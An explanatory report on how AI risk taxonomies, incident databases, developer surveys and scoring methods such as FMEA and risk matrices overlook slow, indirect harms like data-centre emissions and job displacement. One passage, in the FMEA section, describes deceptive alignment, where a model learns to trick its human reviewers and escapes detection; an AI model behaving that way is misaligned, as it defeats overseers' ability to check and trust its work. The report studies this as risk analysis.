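# Environmental cost, human displacement and other indirect AI harms in risk prioritisation

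## What separates indirect and long-term harms from technical failures

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can harm people when they fail, as when a model gives false medical advice. They can also harm people while working as intended, by using electricity and water, taking over paid work, or gradually making human participation unnecessary. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) observe that risk assessments often focus on the technology itself and overlook risks that arise from the interaction between AI systems and society.

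When a shop's chatbot shows one customer another customer's address and order history, the AI component has behaved wrongly, and the loss of privacy is complete within seconds. A data centre for AI models, by contrast, could raise its region's electricity demand for twenty years. To meet that demand, the grid company would keep open a gas-fired power station it had planned to close and pass the cost of new lines on to households. The station's emissions would add a little to illness nearby and a little to warming everywhere. This data centre is hypothetical, but the International Energy Agency expects data centres worldwide to more than double their electricity use by 2030, according to the trade news site PPC Land.

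### Distance and delay

The two cases differ in how many steps lie between the system and the harm, and in how long the harm takes to appear. The leak is a direct technical harm, which follows closely from an AI component behaving wrongly or from someone exploiting it. The data centre does indirect harm, which reaches people through markets, infrastructure, institutions or the environment. The number of steps and the delay vary separately, even though in these two cases the direct harm is also the faster one.

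Whether a harm is indirect is separate from how long it takes to appear. A hospital model that overlooks a small tumour on a scan does direct harm, because the patient's treatment depends on that reading, yet the patient may not fall ill for three years. An indirect harm can arrive within hours. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) describe how AI could help a state track another state's hidden missiles and submarines. The second state, afraid of losing its power to strike back, would then feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. The harm would be indirect because no AI system need take part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this scenario is.

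Some delayed harms, like the missed tumour, can be traced to the day a model made a particular error. The data centre's effect on health is a slow harm, meaning one that builds up over years from many small contributions rather than occurring at a single moment.

The number of steps between an AI system and a harm also depends on where one starts counting. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, early commentary blamed the car's vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The harm was about as direct as possible when counted from the car, but its earlier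 causes were commercial. The labels "direct" and "indirect" do not capture those causes because they describe only the path from the system to the person it harms.

### Harm without a malfunction

A data centre can raise its neighbours' electricity bills without any error in its models. Better engineering can even increase an indirect harm, because a model that processes invoices reliably will displace more clerks than one whose work somebody has to check. Zwetsloot and Dafoe draw a historical parallel with the European railway system before the First World War. The trains ran as designed, but their interlocking timetables meant that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, this helped to bring on the war and to widen it.

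Indirect harms can begin with or without a malfunction. For example, a faulty trading model might set off a fall in prices that shrinks the pensions of people who have never heard of the model. However, a search for faults will miss any harm that was not caused by one.

### Hazard, risk, likelihood and severity

Risk analysts distinguish between several terms that people mix up in everyday speech. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as customer records that a chatbot can access or the power station that serves the data centre. Risk also involves chance. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adopts the Society for Risk Analysis's wording and defines an AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" associated with developing or deploying AI. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) follows the OECD, an intergovernmental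 body of mostly rich countries, in using "risk" for the possibility of damage and "harm" for damage that has already happened. Likelihood is how probable an outcome is within a stated period. Severity is how bad the outcome would be, on a scale that each framework defines for itself.

This vocabulary suits the chatbot well. An assessor can ask how many leaks to expect in a year and how badly a typical leak harms the people it exposes. It suits the data centre less well. The data centre is almost certain to draw power, so estimating likelihood is of little use. Most of the uncertainty is about the size of the harm: how much extra illness there will be, how much will be added to each bill, and for how many years. Because the size is unknown, it is still reasonable to call this a risk, but an assessor who pictures a single event that either happens or does not will have trouble describing it.

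### Two meanings of human displacement

"Human displacement" can refer to two outcomes of very different scale. In job displacement, people lose paid work, or the chance to get it, because AI does the tasks. A firm that stops hiring junior translators for this reason displaces people even if it lays nobody off. Human replacement is a scenario in which AI takes over most roles in the economy, government and culture, so that people lose influence or AI supersedes them altogether.

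Job displacement and human replacement could each happen without the other. A country might lose many jobs while people still run its courts and elections, or its officials might hand most of their decisions to AI while employment holds steady. Economists can look for job displacement in employment records, but human replacement has not happened and may never happen, so the case for treating it as a risk rests much more on argument than on measurement. Both are indirect harms, and neither has to be slow. A wave of layoffs, for example, can happen within a single quarter.

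### Environmental damage in older safety engineering

Engineering definitions of safety included environmental damage long before data centres became a concern. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi et al., 2025) cites work from 1983 for a definition that covers environmental damage as well as death, injury and loss of property. It also gives the definition in IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, which is "freedom from unacceptable risk" of physical injury, or of damage to people's health, to property or to the environment.

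Those words alone could cover the emissions of a plant that runs perfectly, if somebody judged the emissions unacceptable. But the standard chiefly concerns functional safety, which is narrower. Functional safety means that a system responds correctly to its inputs and so controls physical dangers. If a controller misreads a pressure sensor and a tank bursts into a river, functional safety has failed. Smoke from the same plant's normal operation is not a failure of this kind, no matter how much smoke there is.

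Engineers who leave the smoke out may still think it harmful. In many countries, an environmental regulator deals with it through permits and limits. Similarly, a harm may be missing from a list of AI risks because the people who drew up the list ranked it low, set a scope that excludes it, or expected another institution to handle it. Only the first reason is a judgement about how much the harm matters.

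### Where the taxonomies put these harms

Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose adding a structural perspective to the common division of AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which a person uses it unethically. They argue that both labels direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, and so to remedies that change one agent, such as making an engineer more careful or denying a criminal access to the tool. A structural perspective considers how AI alters the incentives and surroundings in which everyone acts. In many situations, the risk stays about the same even if one agent behaves better.

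Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples of structural risk include labour displacement, which can occur because AI makes it more attractive for firms to substitute capital for labour. An employer who declines to automate may lose business to one who does. Their examples do not include AI's own electricity use, but they mention climate change as a bad outcome that can come about without anyone wanting it, and data centres fit that pattern. Structural risk differs from indirect harm because direct harms can also have structural causes, a point Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate with the Uber crash. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) likewise treats social structures as shaping the risks and the risks as forming part of those structures.

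Other researchers sort by the kind of harm. In 2022 Laura Weidinger and colleagues published a taxonomy that divides the risks from language models, the systems behind chatbots, into six groups: discrimination, hate speech and exclusion; information hazards; misinformation harms; malicious uses; human-computer interaction harms; and environmental and socioeconomic harms. The chatbot's leak would go under information hazards, while the data centre's emissions and the clerk's lost job would both go under the last group. In 2023, according to Rao and colleagues, Weidinger's team added three layers at which harm can originate: the system's technical capability, people's interaction with it, and its systemic impact on the wider setting. These layers reflect a harm's distance from the system better than the six groups do.

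Putting emissions and jobs under one heading can blur both. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) tabulates the risks of AI ethics separately from those of AI safety, a term whose scope is disputed, and lists "Automation, Access, and Environmental Harms" on the ethics side. The category's definition concerns widely used applications that benefit some groups more than others, and does not mention the environment.

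Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland maintain the broadest collection, a public database called the MIT AI Risk Repository. Slattery and colleagues extracted 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. They first tried to sort the risks into Weidinger's six groups, then revised the categories until every relevant risk had a place. The risks that most often failed to fit concerned system safety and failures, security vulnerabilities, and competition or weak governance among AI developers. This line of taxonomies therefore included socioeconomic and environmental harm from the start and added a separate domain for technical failure later.

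The finished scheme has seven domains and 24 subdomains. Domain 6, socioeconomic and environmental harm, contains six of them:

| Subdomain | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 6.1 Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | Power and resources gathering in the hands of those who own or control powerful AI |
| 6.2 Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | Automation of jobs, worse jobs, exploitative dependence of workers on employers |
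| 6.3 Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | AI-made art, writing, code or inventions that destabilise systems reliant on human work |
| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | Races between developers or states that make unsafe releases more likely |
| 6.5 Governance failure | Rules and oversight that fall behind the technology |
| 6.6 Environmental harm | Energy use of data centres; materials and carbon footprint of hardware |

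Neither unemployment nor human replacement has its own subdomain. Unemployment belongs mainly in 6.2. Parts of human replacement would fall under 6.1 and 6.3, parts under loss of human agency in domain 5, and parts under domain 7 if AI systems pursued goals of their own.

The Repository also classifies risks by cause, but not by how distant or delayed the harm is. Its timing category separates risks that occur before a system's deployment from those that occur after it, so the leaked address and the missed tumour fall in the same class. Its intent category counts a risk as "intentional" if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. Taken literally, this definition covers the data centre's emissions, which the operator expects but does not want. One framework in the Repository, by Chin (2025), comes closer to distinguishing risks by speed. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository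 Update* (2025), Chin analyses sudden and gradual loss of control as two separate risks, alongside environmental risk.

General lists of AI risk usually include indirect harm. Slattery and colleagues found socioeconomic and environmental harm in more than 75% of the documents they reviewed, and the same was true of AI system safety. By comparison, 7% of frameworks covered risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3% covered the welfare of AI systems. Slattery and colleagues also name socioeconomic and environmental harm as an area where new taxonomies duplicate old ones.

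That percentage covers the whole domain. The share for job loss, devaluation of human effort or environmental harm alone can be no higher, and is probably much lower, because the average framework covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains. A framework could count towards domain 6 by covering competitive dynamics or governance failure without mentioning jobs or emissions. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) notes that competitive dynamics and governance failure bear more directly on the safety of AI systems than the rest of the domain does. Two of the Repository's rules may also lower the count for single subdomains. Coders put each risk in the one category that fitted best, so a passage about illustrators losing work to image generators would count under 6.2 or 6.3 but not both. They also excluded documents about a single type of risk, which rules out specialist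 studies of AI's energy use.

Researchers who have applied the subdomains individually have found some of them thinly covered. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance* finds that subdomains 6.1, 6.2, 6.3 and 6.6 appear infrequently in the US federal documents it examines. Of the 38 documents that mention environmental harm, 2 cover it well. No subdomain is covered well in more than half of the documents that mention it, but 2 in 38 is still low. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) compares the Repository's categories with a taxonomy of AI harms drawn from Reddit comments, and finds no equivalent of environmental harm in the Reddit taxonomy. One possible reason is that people who write about AI online describe what happened to them while using it, which would not include emissions from a distant power station.

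The Repository cannot show how likely or severe any of these harms is, because Slattery and colleagues did not record either. Its categories have still become a common basis for assessing both, including in a Delphi study, which surveyed 272 experts over repeated rounds.

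## What developers and incident databases count as an AI failure

A taxonomy can list environmental harm and job loss without changing what anybody checks before releasing a product. Much of that checking falls to people who adapt a pre-trained model to a product such as a customer service chatbot. Somebody else has trained the model on a large dataset for general tasks. Gao and colleagues call the people who adapt it downstream developers, and studied which AI failures worry them, what steps they take against those failures and what obstacles they meet.

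### Interviews about "AI safety"

Gao and colleagues defined an AI failure as an AI component behaving in an unintended, incorrect or unsafe way that causes immediate technical harm. They drew the definition from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. It excludes a data centre that runs as designed and a firm that uses a reliable model instead of hiring new staff.

The interviewers began more broadly, by asking for participants' views on "AI safety". They had contacted 667 users of Hugging Face, the largest public registry of pre-trained models, and 13 took part, along with five developers from the researchers' own professional network. Two interviews yielded nothing useful, which left 16, each about an hour long.

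Participants mostly answered with faults they had seen in their own work. One tested whether a chatbot's answers broke local laws or caused offence. Another listed stolen data, racist output, serious bugs in code copied from a model, and hallucination, which is language models' tendency to state falsehoods as fact. A third named privacy and hallucination.

Other answers concerned carbon emissions or a superintelligence replacing humans. Gao and colleagues describe these as digressions, and the interviewers steered the conversation back to technical failures. Yet they also write that participants focused on engineering failures "organically". These descriptions may both be partly true, since the answers about offence, bugs and privacy came at the beginning of the interviews. Ethics rules prevent the researchers from releasing the transcripts, so outsiders cannot count how many participants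 raised emissions or superintelligence, or learn what they would have said if the interviewers had let them continue.

Gao and colleagues grouped what they had heard in these interviews into eight concerns and asked 86 developers, recruited through a paid survey platform, to rate the importance of each from 1 to 5. Two of the researchers then used the same eight concerns to label all 874 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of 13 January 2025. An incident could have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

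| Concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) | Mean importance (1–5) | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of fine-tuning data (used to adapt the model) | 7 | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Data leaks and privacy breaches | 8 | 4.55 | 2.1% |
| Content of pre-training data | 5 | 4.52 | 0.5% |
| Storage and handling of data | 4 | 4.35 | 3.1% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Reliability and robustness | 8 | 4.27 | 50.3% |
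| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 30.9% |

The ratings are too close together to show much about priorities, even among these eight. They also have little relation to the incident shares. Fine-tuning data has the highest rating but accounts for 7.6% of incidents, while reliability problems appear in half of them. Gao and colleagues attribute the low counts for data problems to the database's user perspective, since people outside a company can see a car run a red light but rarely see what is in a training set. A harm's share of recorded incidents therefore depends partly on who can notice it.

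These figures don't show that developers rank indirect harms low, because the survey had no item on emissions or lost jobs and the people labelling incidents had no label for either. Gao and colleagues say that indirect harms were outside their scope. That choice is defensible in a study of how software teams prevent faults, because a developer's thoughts on superintelligence reveal little about how they test a chatbot. But it would be a mistake to read the eight concerns as a complete list of what developers care about.

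### Studies that asked about the environment

In *Sustainability of Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, De Martino, Lambiase and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight practitioners who build machine learning software and then surveyed 203 more. They asked survey respondents to rank the environmental, social and economic dimensions of sustainability. Of the 203, 90 ranked the environmental dimension first, more than for either of the other two.

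This is the nearest thing to a comparison between environmental harm and the failures on Gao and colleagues' list, because the social dimension included privacy, fairness and transparency. The comparison is loose, since the word "sustainability" already makes people think of the environment and the researchers screened out people who knew little about the subject. In the first round, 150 of 300 recruits dropped out because they lacked experience with machine learning or knowledge of sustainability. Two thirds of the answers also date from August 2023.

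Many respondents said their teams acted on the concern. About 67% reported optimising processor use to save energy, and 36% reported making models smaller. A third had used CodeCarbon, a tool that estimates the emissions from running a program, and 22% had never used any sustainability tool.

It is hard to tell how much of this is environmental concern, because the same steps save money or improve the product. One interviewee worked on drones whose onboard decision system drew 15 watts. Cutting that to 10 watts would lengthen a flight from 1 hour 45 minutes to 1 hour 52, and a customer might then need fewer drones. Battery life gives that team a reason to save energy whatever its members think about the climate, and a chatbot team that buys computing from a cloud provider doesn't have that reason.

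Organisations that use AI in their daily operations, whether or not they build any of it, seem to do less about its environmental impact. In *How Do Companies Manage the Environmental Sustainability of AI?*, Sampatsing, Vos and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 people at 10 such organisations in the Netherlands in the spring of 2024. All 11 knew that AI had environmental costs. Nine named efficiency, meaning savings of time and money, as a main reason for adopting it. One organisation monitored the carbon footprint of its AI. Four other participants tracked tokens, the small chunks of text that suppliers use to measure usage, and could have roughly estimated emissions from them but had not. Six reported no effort to reduce the impact.

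Eleven people found largely through personal contacts and a consulting firm's network cannot represent Dutch business, but the difficulty of finding them is informative. The researchers had hoped for about 15, and several willing candidates knew too little about how their employers adopted AI or dealt with its environmental impact.

Some organisations in these interviews did rank environmental harm low. At one bank, a board responsible for AI considered the environmental impact and judged it very small, though the bank's own sustainable IT lead disagreed. Other participants had left the matter to somebody else. The founder of a small data science firm, which owned no hardware, felt unable to do anything about emissions and relied on suppliers such as Microsoft to address them. An IT consultant described colleagues who suspected that their work harmed the environment but did not know what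 to change, while the company's sustainability department knew what should change but not how to implement it.

Neither study offers comparable figures for job displacement. When labour came up in Sampatsing and colleagues' interviews, it was as a benefit. A software architecture lead at a large electronics manufacturer said that the firm had adopted AI to work faster, so that "we do not need so many engineers to do the work". An economist might count this as job displacement, but the firm would see it as the software working as intended and probably wouldn't record it as a failure.

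### The reasons developers give

Interviewees in the Dutch study often answered "not yet". One product owner explained that the first challenge was to get a working product, and that sustainability would come after. Teams also put off work on other hazards. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) reports interviews with eight people whose work touches on hazard analysis, the structured search for what could go wrong with a system. Outside regulated industries, teams often skipped this analysis because it took a long time and nobody was sure of the best way to do it. Some organisations avoided it because a company is easier to blame for a hazard it has already found.

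Gao and colleagues found that 74% of the developers they surveyed agreed that a shortage of money and time made direct failures hard to handle, and 79% said the same of unclear policy. Those developers still tested for direct failures, so lack of time and guidance cannot by itself explain why indirect harms are given lower priority.

A more likely difference is that hardly anyone outside the team asks about energy. A developer of banking software told Gao and colleagues that customers particularly cared about privacy. Among De Martino and colleagues' respondents, the most commonly cited obstacle to sustainability was a lack of government incentives (36%), while a third cited a lack of motivation and 28% a lack of incentives from customers.

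Measurement is a further obstacle. *Developer Attitudes and Practices Towards Optimizing Software Energy Consumption* (2026) reports a survey of 134 software developers, not all of whom work on AI. Energy was rarely a main objective for them. About two thirds tried to improve things that may affect energy use, such as running time, even when energy was not a goal. Few measured energy use regularly, even among those who said they cared about it, and many used running time or processor load as a stand-in. These stand-ins can be unreliable because a program that spreads its work over more processors may finish sooner and still use more electricity.

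AI developers who want better figures have a limited choice of tools. *Green AI* (2025) reviews 16 that measure AI's environmental impact. Half are Python software packages, which are easy to install but give rough estimates. Dashboards from large technology companies use detailed data from inside the data centre, but they are proprietary. Few of the tools cover water or raw materials, so a team would often have no figure for its chatbot's water use to put in a risk register.

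Five of Sampatsing and colleagues' 11 participants complained that the big suppliers disclose too little or take too little responsibility. Customers may be unable to measure their emissions, but they can probably still reduce them through their choice of model. *Small is Sufficient* (2025) estimates that choosing smaller models that still perform well would cut the energy used to run AI models, excluding training, by 27.8%. That is the potential saving across all users, and one team's share would be tiny. One Dutch consultant's organisation already sent easy questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of the larger GPT-4.

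### How incident databases work

Developers can also learn from failures elsewhere, which is largely why incident databases exist. The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020 and is modelled on aviation's shared accident records, which have helped make flying safer. Anybody can submit a published report, usually a news story, through a web form. Editors review the submissions and group those about the same event. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the version of 10 March 2025.

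*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the database's definition of an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". The formal version adds that the harm may be to people, property or the environment. The paper also proposes two further categories. An issue is a harm attributed to an AI system that has not yet happened or been noticed. A variant is an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as one already on file, so editors don't have to open a new entry each time a chatbot repeats a mistake.

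The "issue" category was proposed because the editors were holding back reports that seemed important. At least nine concerned facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. The editors were waiting for a known case in which the system had misidentified a Palestinian, which would count as an event. They could instead have treated the system's existence as a violation of privacy and of the right to be free from discrimination. But an incident must also be something that would not have happened without the AI system, and human guards at the same checkpoint might do comparable harm.

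Two other collections use different definitions. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) defines an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event (or 'trigger') that becomes public" and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. The OECD's 2024 definition is broader, covering a circumstance or series of events as well as a single event, and including harm that an AI system leads to indirectly. The harms it lists include injury to health, breaches of labour rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment.

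### A data centre and a fall in hiring

Suppose the hypothetical data centre from the previous section keeps its gas-fired power station open, and over twenty years the smoke causes some extra lung disease nearby. The AI Incident Database would have no incident to record, because the harm did not happen on a particular day, nobody could trace any patient's illness to the data centre, and the power station might have stayed open for other customers anyway. The "issue" category fits better, because the extra illness is an undetected harm. However, McGregor and colleagues meant an issue as a warning that an incident is likely to follow, and none would follow here. The "variant" category does not fit either, because a variant needs an earlier incident to attach to.

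The word "sudden" in AIAAIC's definition excludes the smoke even more clearly. A fire in the backup generators or a public dispute over the site's permits might qualify, because each has a date and would attract reporters. An entry about the fire would still leave out two decades of electricity use. The OECD's definition could cover the emissions themselves, as a circumstance that leads indirectly to harm. But software compiles the OECD's public incident monitor from news reports, so a harm that fits the definition is included only if the news covers it.

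Suppose the translation agencies in one city together used to take on 60 trainees a year, but take on only 40 a year for three years because a model drafts the easy texts. Sixty people miss a start in the profession, but none of them has lost a job or can show that one of the missing places would have been theirs. If one agency announces that it is closing its trainee scheme because of AI, a database editor might accept the announcement as an event, and the record would then cover that agency's share of the sixty. The whole decline could perhaps count as harm to a community under the OECD's definition, but not as a breach of labour rights, since firms may lawfully hire fewer people.

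The AI Incident Database does include harm to workers. Gao and colleagues mention an entry about an automated personnel system that dismissed employees without human oversight. The sixty people in the example, by contrast, are never hired because software does the work. An editor can identify an event, a victim and a faulty system only in the dismissals.

### Counts of environmental and labour entries

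Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, went through the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC by hand and collected 499 incidents involving generative AI. Malicious use contributed to 198 of them. AI's demands on resources, including human labour as well as physical resources, contributed to three. Environmental harms were so rare that the researchers left them out of a chart of harms and their causes.

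There is no equally clear figure for lost work. Li and colleagues count 80 cases of undisclosed or unwelcome use, including controversies over AI images replacing human artists' work. The category also includes students who used AI to cheat, so the total is not a count of displaced workers.

Li and colleagues warn that harms which build up over time are unlikely to appear in incident databases. Their own coding rules, though individually reasonable, widen this gap in coverage. When a report did not make clear whether anyone had come to harm, they assumed the worst case. For example, after a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as if the decision had been wrong. But they refused to speculate about slow harms. An image generator that copied an artist's work could count as a copyright violation, but not as a step towards the devaluation of human artists.

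A slow harm can still become visible when somebody reacts to it. Several magazines received so many poor AI-written stories that they closed their online submission pages. Li and colleagues created a new category for cases like this, "overburdening ecosystems", which refers to creative or professional ecosystems rather than natural ones. The submission pages closed on specific dates, but the loss of openings for new writers is gradual and has no date.

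Richards and colleagues' analysis also leaves out what they describe as the general harm to the environment implied in all AI use, even though the database's formal definition mentions the environment. They sorted the incidents by who or what was harmed, and their "Nature" group covers only explicit harm, as when an AI monitoring system misses poachers who then kill rhinos. If every use of AI does some environmental harm, a label for that harm would apply to all 962 incidents, so it would not help tell them apart.

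### From the record to the next assessment

These counts affect what people look for next. In its risk management guidance, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology advises organisations to prioritise risks by their projected impact. Li and colleagues treat prevalence, or how often a risk causes harm in practice, as one of two key factors in judging that impact, along with who is at risk. They use their incident counts to suggest where to act first, but caution that the data are probably not representative. An assessor who misses that caution may see three entries for resource use beside 198 for malicious use and give resource use a low frequency score, even though data centres draw power continuously.

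Gao and colleagues' study has a tighter version of this loop. They took their definition of failure from the AI Incident Database, used it to keep their interviews on topic, derived eight labels from the interviews and applied those labels to incidents in the same database. The comparison worked for its purpose. For instance, they found that irresponsible use had the lowest importance rating but accounted for nearly a third of incidents, and concluded that developers should pay it more attention. But no result of the comparison could have led them to conclude the same about electricity or hiring.

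Incident records also influence the people who will carry out later assessments. Richards and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which students in a university machine learning course worked with the AI Incident Database and came away with a better understanding of AI harms and a stronger sense of urgency about them. A course built on press reports of crashes, deepfakes and biased software would presumably create urgency about those harms in particular.

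Some sources outside the incident databases do cover indirect harms. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which draws on published frameworks rather than incidents, includes both environmental harm and declining employment. An incident database can reasonably leave out energy use if someone else records it. Electricity meters and employment surveys can pick up gradual changes that a list of events would miss, though working out how much of a change is due to AI takes further analysis. An assessor who wants to compare the harm from a data leak with the harm from a data centre has to add those records separately, because a search of the incident databases will find the leak but probably not the data centre.

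## How risk scoring treats slow and widely spread harms

Many organisations use scores to decide which risks to deal with first. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways a system can fail and multiplies three ratings for each one. In a risk matrix, a team places each risk in a table by likelihood and severity. Either method can give a slow harm a low priority, and FMEA can leave it out entirely, even when nobody has decided that it matters less.

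### Failure mode and effects analysis, step by step

Car makers expect their suppliers to use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a brochure from the German car industry's quality centre, VDA QMC, describes it as the fundamental method of technical risk management and gives "zero-defect products" as the aim. Radiotherapy clinics also use FMEA. In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022) proposed extending the clinics' version to AI and worked through an example.

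In the example, a scanner produces an image, a model marks suspected tumours on it, and a physician interprets the result and decides on treatment. The team first maps these steps. It then lists the ways each step could fail, with the causes of each failure and its effect on the patient. Every cause gets three ratings from 1 to 10:

- **Occurrence (O)** runs from a failure in fewer than 0.01% of cases to one in more than 5%.
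- **Severity (S)** runs from no effect to catastrophic.
- **Lack of detectability (D)** runs from less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that the failure goes unnoticed to more than a 1 in 5 chance.

The product of the three is the risk priority number:

RPN = O × S × D

The team ranks the causes by this number and looks for remedies for those at the top of the list. Among the example's model-related causes, a lack of robustness scores highest, meaning that small changes in a scan can make the model miss a tumour. Mercolli and colleagues rated its occurrence 3, because nobody is expected to tamper with the scans, its severity 8, because a missed tumour can lead to the wrong treatment, and its detection 10, because the error may go unnoticed. The score is therefore 3 × 8 × 10 = 240. A hardware failure scores 5, because it is rare and obvious, and a physician's misreading scores 120.

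The detection rating makes sense here because somebody can act on what they detect. A wrong prescription happens only if the model errs and the physician fails to notice. If the hospital improves the physicians' review enough to lower the detection rating from 10 to 2, the score falls from 240 to 48, and patients really are safer.

Mercolli and colleagues caution that their ratings are generic and that real ones would be subjective, because reliable data are often missing. They also question whether multiplying the three ratings is meaningful.

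### An illustrative score for electricity

Suppose a company running a chatbot adds electricity use to its FMEA. The ratings are invented for illustration. For a single request, severity is 1 because nobody could notice the effect, occurrence is 10 because every request uses electricity, and detection is 1 because a meter records it. Multiplying the three gives a score of 10. If the team instead rates the whole service over ten years, it might raise severity to 7, for a score of 70.

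| What the team scores | O | S | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust imaging model (Mercolli and colleagues) | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Electricity for one request (illustrative) | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Electricity for the whole service over ten years (illustrative) | 10 | 7 | 1 | 70 |
| A constant, catastrophic and fully visible harm (illustrative) | 10 | 10 | 1 | 100 |

The last row is the most worrying because a detection rating of 1 caps the score at 100, so a catastrophe that happened every day in plain sight would rank below the imaging model. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, makes the general objection that easier detection can reduce the score enormously without reducing the hazard.

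Metering the chatbot's electricity use does not reduce it, so the team could reinterpret the detection rating as the chance that nobody intervenes before the harm occurs. If no one involved has the authority to cut electricity use, the rating becomes 10 and the ten-year score rises from 70 to 700, nearly three times the imaging model's score. Electricity's rank therefore depends on how the team defines "detection", even though the facts are the same.

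The same feature of the formula raises the scores of hidden failures. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies an extended form of FMEA to deceptive alignment, in which training rewards a model for tricking its human reviewers. It rates severity as catastrophic, occurrence as low but above zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low, because the deception is by definition not obvious. It concludes that the extreme score justifies substantial investment in studying and reducing the risk. That may well be right, but part of the score comes from how hard the failure is to see, which can never raise the score for electricity use.

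### Harms without a failure mode

In practice the team would probably not score the electricity at all, because it scores failures, such as the faulty data transfer, faulty predictions and wrong treatment in the hospital example. A model that finds every tumour can use a great deal of power without any failure for the team to list.

A team could create a row by setting a limit of, say, 5 watt-hours per scan and treating anything above it as a failure. The row would then cover only the excess, leaving the first 5 watt-hours of every scan out of the analysis. Job displacement is even harder to include. If a hospital buys the model so that it can employ fewer radiologists, the job losses result from the model working as intended.

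The severity scale is another obstacle. According to Krisper, the usual FMEA scale combines four kinds of effect: annoyance, failure of secondary functions, failure of primary functions, and failure of safety. VDA QMC says that in the car industry's analysis of manufacturing processes, severity includes effects on the maker's own plant, the plant that receives the part, and the end user. These groups do not include people who live near the power station.

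FMEA can cover effects far outside the product, provided that they start with a failure. In Touzet and colleagues' example, a deceptive model goes on to cause economic or physical damage. When electricity use is missing from an FMEA, it is because the method covers only the effects of failures, not because electricity use was ranked low.

### The likelihood-by-severity matrix

An assessor can use a risk matrix without identifying a failure mode. They pick a row for likelihood and a column for severity, and the cell where they meet gives the priority. The severity scale can explicitly include environmental harm. The US military's system safety standard, for example, covers death or injury, environmental impact and monetary loss, according to AcqNotes' *Risk & Safety Management*.

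A scoring scheme that includes environmental harm can still rank risks badly. Krisper retells an example by the risk analyst Tony Cox, which uses an earlier edition of the same military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency category, "frequent". The one-ounce spill counts as negligible in severity and gets a medium priority, while the ten-pound leak counts as marginal or critical and gets a high one. Yet over a 168-hour week the first machine spills 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

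The matrix produces this result because the assessor judges severity one spill at a time and the top frequency category has no upper limit. A rate of 840 spills a week therefore counts the same as one a week. A chatbot's electricity use is similar, because each request uses a negligible amount but the number of requests is enormous.

Risk matrices can also rank frequent, small harms too high. In Krisper's example, a car leaks half a litre of oil every week and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. On his scales the car scores 2 × 3 = 6 and the plane 4 × 1 = 4, although the plane loses 200 litres a year. Krisper puts the car's annual loss at about 100 litres, but 52 half-litres make only 26, so the ranking error is larger than he says. Matrices therefore have no fixed bias against slow harms, and the result depends on where the designers put the boundaries between categories.

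The United Kingdom's public register of national emergencies uses a matrix with five levels on each axis. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) shows the highest likelihood level as anything above 25%. An event with a 30% chance and one that is certain would therefore get the same likelihood rating, even though the certain event's expected loss is more than three times as large if the two are equally severe. This matters for harms that are close to certain, such as a data centre's power use.

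### Time horizons

Likelihood is always estimated over a period, and the choice of period affects slow harms most. The UK register estimates the chance that a non-malicious risk will occur within five years, but uses two years for malicious risks because those threats change faster. In its comments on the 2023 edition, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, welcomed the change from two years to five for non-malicious risks.

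Suppose an organisation treats a risk as severe if it could cause $100 billion of damage, and an AI-related harm costs $5 billion a year. The harm would take twenty years to reach that threshold. Over a five-year horizon it would total $25 billion, a quarter of the threshold. A single disaster that cost $100 billion in the third year would qualify at once, even though the two losses would be equal by the twentieth year.

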